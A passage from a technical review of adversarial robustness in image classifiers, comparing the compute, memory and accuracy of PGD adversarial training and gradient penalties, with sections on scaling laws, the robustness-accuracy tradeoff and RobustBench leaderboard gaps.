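These counts weight all passes equally. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, count arithmetic operations instead. A backward pass that updates the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, because each layer needs one gradient for its input and another for its weights. An attack step needs only the input gradient, so its forward and backward passes together take about as much arithmetic as two forward passes. Ordinary training therefore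 takes as much arithmetic as three forward passes, and $K$-step training as much as $2K + 3$. By the same reasoning, the exact penalty takes six: one for the forward pass, one for the backward pass to the pixels, and four to differentiate through both.

| Training method | Passes | Passes relative to ordinary training | Passes relative to the penalty | Arithmetic relative to the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
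| Ordinary | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| One attack step | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Two attack steps | 6 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Three attack steps | 8 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Seven attack steps | 16 | 8 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Ten attack steps | 22 | 11 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

The break-even point is 1.5 steps by either count. TRADES with ten steps takes slightly more arithmetic than the table shows, because its loss uses the clean image as well as the attacked one. Bartoldson and colleagues put the total at 27 forward passes, or nine times as much as ordinary training.

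Swin-B took 2.5 times as long to train with the penalty as with ordinary training, and 3.9 times as long with PGD-3, close to the pass counts. Pass counts don't always predict time this well. In Finlay and Oberman's experiments, the exact penalty took almost five times as long as ordinary training and saved only 9 to 18% compared with PGD-7, although the counts predict a saving of more than two thirds. Free training takes about as long as ordinary training, so the penalty has no speed advantage over free training.

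### Memory, training length and tuning

Backpropagation needs the intermediate values from the forward pass. PGD can discard them after each attack step, so its peak memory use does not grow with the number of steps. Double backpropagation has to keep the values from both the forward pass and the first backward pass until the final pass ends, so it should need roughly twice as much memory as ordinary training. If the graphics card's memory is already full, the trainer has to use smaller batches or recompute some values, and either can reduce the time saved.

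Arithmetic precision may matter too. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues timed all the methods without mixed precision, which does part of the work in a faster, less exact number format. Lower precision was one of the two techniques that made PGD training much faster in Wong and colleagues' experiments. It could help the penalty less, because a less exact format can round very small gradients to zero.

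The total time also depends on how many updates a method needs. Ross and Doshi-Velez's strongly regularized networks needed more than usual. The Swin-B networks all trained for 100 epochs, but they started from pretrained weights. If pretraining took 300 epochs of ordinary training and the comparison included it, the penalty would take 1,100 passes for every 1,400 with PGD-3, and the saving would fall from 37% to 21%. Whether to include pretraining depends on whether suitable weights are already available for the task.

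Tuning the penalty weight can eliminate the remaining saving in computation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested other weights by training the finished network for another 30 epochs at each value. Measured as epochs multiplied by passes, the main penalty run took 500, PGD-3 took 800 and each of these trials took 150, so two trials cancel the whole saving of 300. Adversarial training also needs tuning, but in this case its recipe came from an earlier study that had already tuned it.

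### How robust accuracy grows with compute

Bartoldson and colleagues carried out 238 training runs on CIFAR-10 to find out how much robustness additional compute buys. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, using TRADES with ten attack steps at 8/255. They then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on attacked test images. For a network with $N$ weights and $D$ training images as good as real ones, it is

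$$\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48.$$

A larger network reduces the first term of the loss, more images reduce the second, and nothing reduces the third. A straight line fitted to the results gives robust accuracy as 1.2575 minus 0.7496 times the loss. These accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack and tend to be about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

With 316 million weights and 100 million images, the three terms are 0.06, 0.14 and 0.48, and the predicted accuracy is 74.5%. Halving the first two terms takes 18 times as many weights and 20 times as many images. Compute grows with the product of weights and images, so this requires more than 360 times the compute and raises the predicted accuracy to only 82%.

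With unlimited weights and images, the first formula fitted by Bartoldson and colleagues gives a loss of 0.48 and an accuracy of about 90%. This ceiling is uncertain, because their second formula gives a minimum loss of 0.52, which corresponds to 87%. For synthetic images of the quality available to them, the first formula gives a minimum loss of 0.56, or about 84%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take $10^{30}$ operations, about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their best model took just over $10^{21}$, so the estimate extends the curve by almost nine orders of magnitude. It is good evidence that scaling is a slow route to robustness, but it doesn't reliably support any exact figure.

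The formulas were more useful for dividing a fixed amount of compute between network size and training images. When the synthetic images are good, the number of weights and the number of images should grow at about the same rate. The previous best model had too many weights for its data. With the same training compute, a network of 79 million weights reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the earlier network of 267 million.

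To compare the best model with people, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that fooled it. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid because fewer than two of the four labellers (the three people and GPT-4) gave the original label, and no person gave it confidently. Some of these images clearly show a different class. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and average human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.5%.

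The study was small, and the 90.46% does not measure human robustness because the attack targeted the network rather than people. The agreement with the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. Even so, the invalid images cast doubt on the assumption that an 8/255 perturbation never changes the correct label.

These formulas describe only TRADES training, and accuracy with gradient penalties could level off earlier or later. Reznik and colleagues provide limited evidence from two penalized Swin networks. Going from Swin-B to Swin-L raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points with the penalty and 3.7 points with MIMIR, but each result comes from 1,000 images, and two sizes are too few to fit a curve.

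### Whether robustness and accuracy conflict

Robust training also lowers clean accuracy, which makes a ceiling on robust accuracy matter more. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue that this loss may be unavoidable, and prove that it is for an artificial problem. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Its first feature equals $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

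Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average predicts the label well. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ can move the mean to $-0.03y$, which reduces this classifier's accuracy to less than 1%. The attack barely changes the first feature, which is $+1$ or $-1$, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

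No classifier can have the best of both. After the attack, the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. The classifier then sees a first feature that indicates one label and weak features that indicate the other. The same combination occurs without an attack in the 5% of examples whose first feature is wrong, and there the weak features are the ones to trust. A classifier that trusts them gets the attacked examples wrong, and one that doesn't makes mistakes on clean data. If the clean accuracy is at least $1 - \delta$, the theorem limits the robust accuracy to

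$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta = 19\delta.$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. More training data does not raise these limits, because the conflict is inherent in the problem.

Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of real datasets. With few training images, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As the number of images grew, its clean accuracy fell below that of ordinary training. This result fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that real images contain the same conflict.

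Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that they do not. They call a dataset $r$-separated if any two examples of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For such data they construct a classifier that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. It computes

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest example of class } i}{r}$$

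and predicts the class with the smallest value. For a clean image of class $y$, the value for $y$ is 0 and every other value is at least 2. A perturbation smaller than $r$ changes each value by less than 1, so the value for $y$ remains the smallest.

They then measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between training images of different classes. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.212, almost seven times the usual budget of 0.031. On SVHN it is 0.094 after they removed three mislabelled or very noisy images. A subset of ImageNet also passed the test after similar removals. Tsipras and colleagues' artificial data fails the test because its normal distributions overlap.

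The theorem is correct, but separation is a weak property, because two images are far apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm if a single pixel value differs a lot. If someone gave every CIFAR-10 image a random label, the images would still be separated, apart from any near-duplicates, and the construction would still yield a perfect classifier for them, but it would be useless on new images. The construction also needs the distance to every possible image of each class, while a real classifier has only the training set. Yang and colleagues therefore show that these datasets do not rule out a robust and accurate classifier, but not that anyone can learn one from 50,000 images.

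Their experiments suggest that the difficulty lies in learning. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 44% of attacked test images. A network trained with a gradient penalty managed 25% and 21%, so it was not robust even on its training images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the accuracy of one TRADES network under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and left its clean accuracy about the same. It did not make ordinary adversarial training more robust. The attack was PGD with only ten steps, so the reported accuracies under attack are probably too high.

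A classifier can be perfect by the benchmark's definition and still label some images differently from people. Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images are an example. If an attack turns a horse into a convincing dog, the altered image is still closest to the original horse in pixel distance, so Yang and colleagues' classifier would label it a horse. The benchmark would count that as correct, though most people would disagree.

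### The gap on public leaderboards

Papers on robust models often omit the accuracy of an ordinary network. *VanillaBench* supplies this accuracy for 186 models on the RobustBench leaderboards and subtracts it from each model's clean accuracy. It uses several references, including the best published ordinary model and an ordinary network with the same architecture. For 94 models, no published figure exists for the exact architecture, so it uses the figure for a related architecture. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

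| Dataset and budget | Models | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to the same or a related architecture | Gap to exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

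Much of the gap in clean accuracy to the best ordinary model comes from architecture rather than robust training. On CIFAR-10, the ten models most robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks are only 5.9 points behind the best ordinary model, less than half the average gap for all 98 models. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust models are still 21 points behind.

*VanillaBench* overstates how well its architecture-matched figures isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the references come from different training recipes. Its reference for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 is 96.0%, but the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench has 94.78%, which would make the gap 1.2 points smaller. Many of the best robust models also trained on millions of synthetic images that the ordinary networks did not have. This probably raised their clean accuracy, making the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training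 look too small.

The list also includes models that did not use adversarial training. The small network trained for verification has the largest gap on CIFAR-10, 54.8 points. JARN and the first version of manifold regularization are at the other extreme, with high clean accuracy but almost no robustness. An average over all the models is a rough guide to how much clean accuracy is lost in gaining robustness, and it does not separate the effect of adversarial training from that of gradient regularization.

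### Comparing the two families fairly

Adversarial training and gradient regularization can both trade clean accuracy for robustness, so a comparison between them should hold clean accuracy fixed. On RobustBench, the larger CURE network and Wong and colleagues' fast-trained network have similar clean accuracy, at 83.11% and 83.34%. Under AutoAttack, the CURE network scores 38.50% and the fast-trained network scores 43.21%.

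Comparing a single pair of models can still mislead, because training recipes within a family differ so much. LLR has 86.28% clean accuracy and 52.84% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Seven other CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard have clean accuracies between 86.0% and 86.6% and used no extra or synthetic images. Their robust accuracies range from 41.47% for free training to 58.09%. LLR is more robust than three of them and less robust than the other four.

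Retraining every method in one experiment avoids this problem only if the researchers tune each one. The LLR network that Yang and colleagues trained reached 22% under PGD-10, less than half of what the original LLR network scores under the much stronger AutoAttack. They say they did not aim for the best performance of any method, so their table is poor evidence against gradient penalties.

It is better to give each method the same architecture, data, starting weights and number of tuning runs, train it at several strengths, and compare the resulting curves. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this comparison. Their PGD-3 network has 77.20% clean accuracy. At that clean accuracy, linear interpolation between the results for their two penalty strengths gives the penalty about 51.9% robust accuracy, 4.2 points less than PGD-3.

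The penalty compares better with PGD-3 when compute is held fixed, because PGD-3 can train for only about 63 epochs in the time the penalty takes to train for 100. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that a large CIFAR-10 network would lose 1.2 points of robust accuracy if it were trained on 37% fewer images. If ImageNet behaves similarly, PGD-3 would keep most of its lead. But the formula describes different networks and a different kind of training data, so only an actual training run could confirm this.

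Robust accuracy at one budget also doesn't account for how often attacks happen or how strong they are. If a share $q$ of images are under attack, overall accuracy is $(1-q)$ times clean accuracy plus $q$ times robust accuracy. For attacks at 4/255, the ordinary Swin-B is the most accurate of the three networks when $q$ is below about 11.1%, the penalized network between about 11.1% and 11.3%, and the PGD-3 network above that. For attacks at 1/255, the penalized network is the most accurate when $q$ is between 8% and 58%. The two robust networks are so close at that budget that sampling error could change the 58% limit completely, so training time is a better basis for choosing between them.
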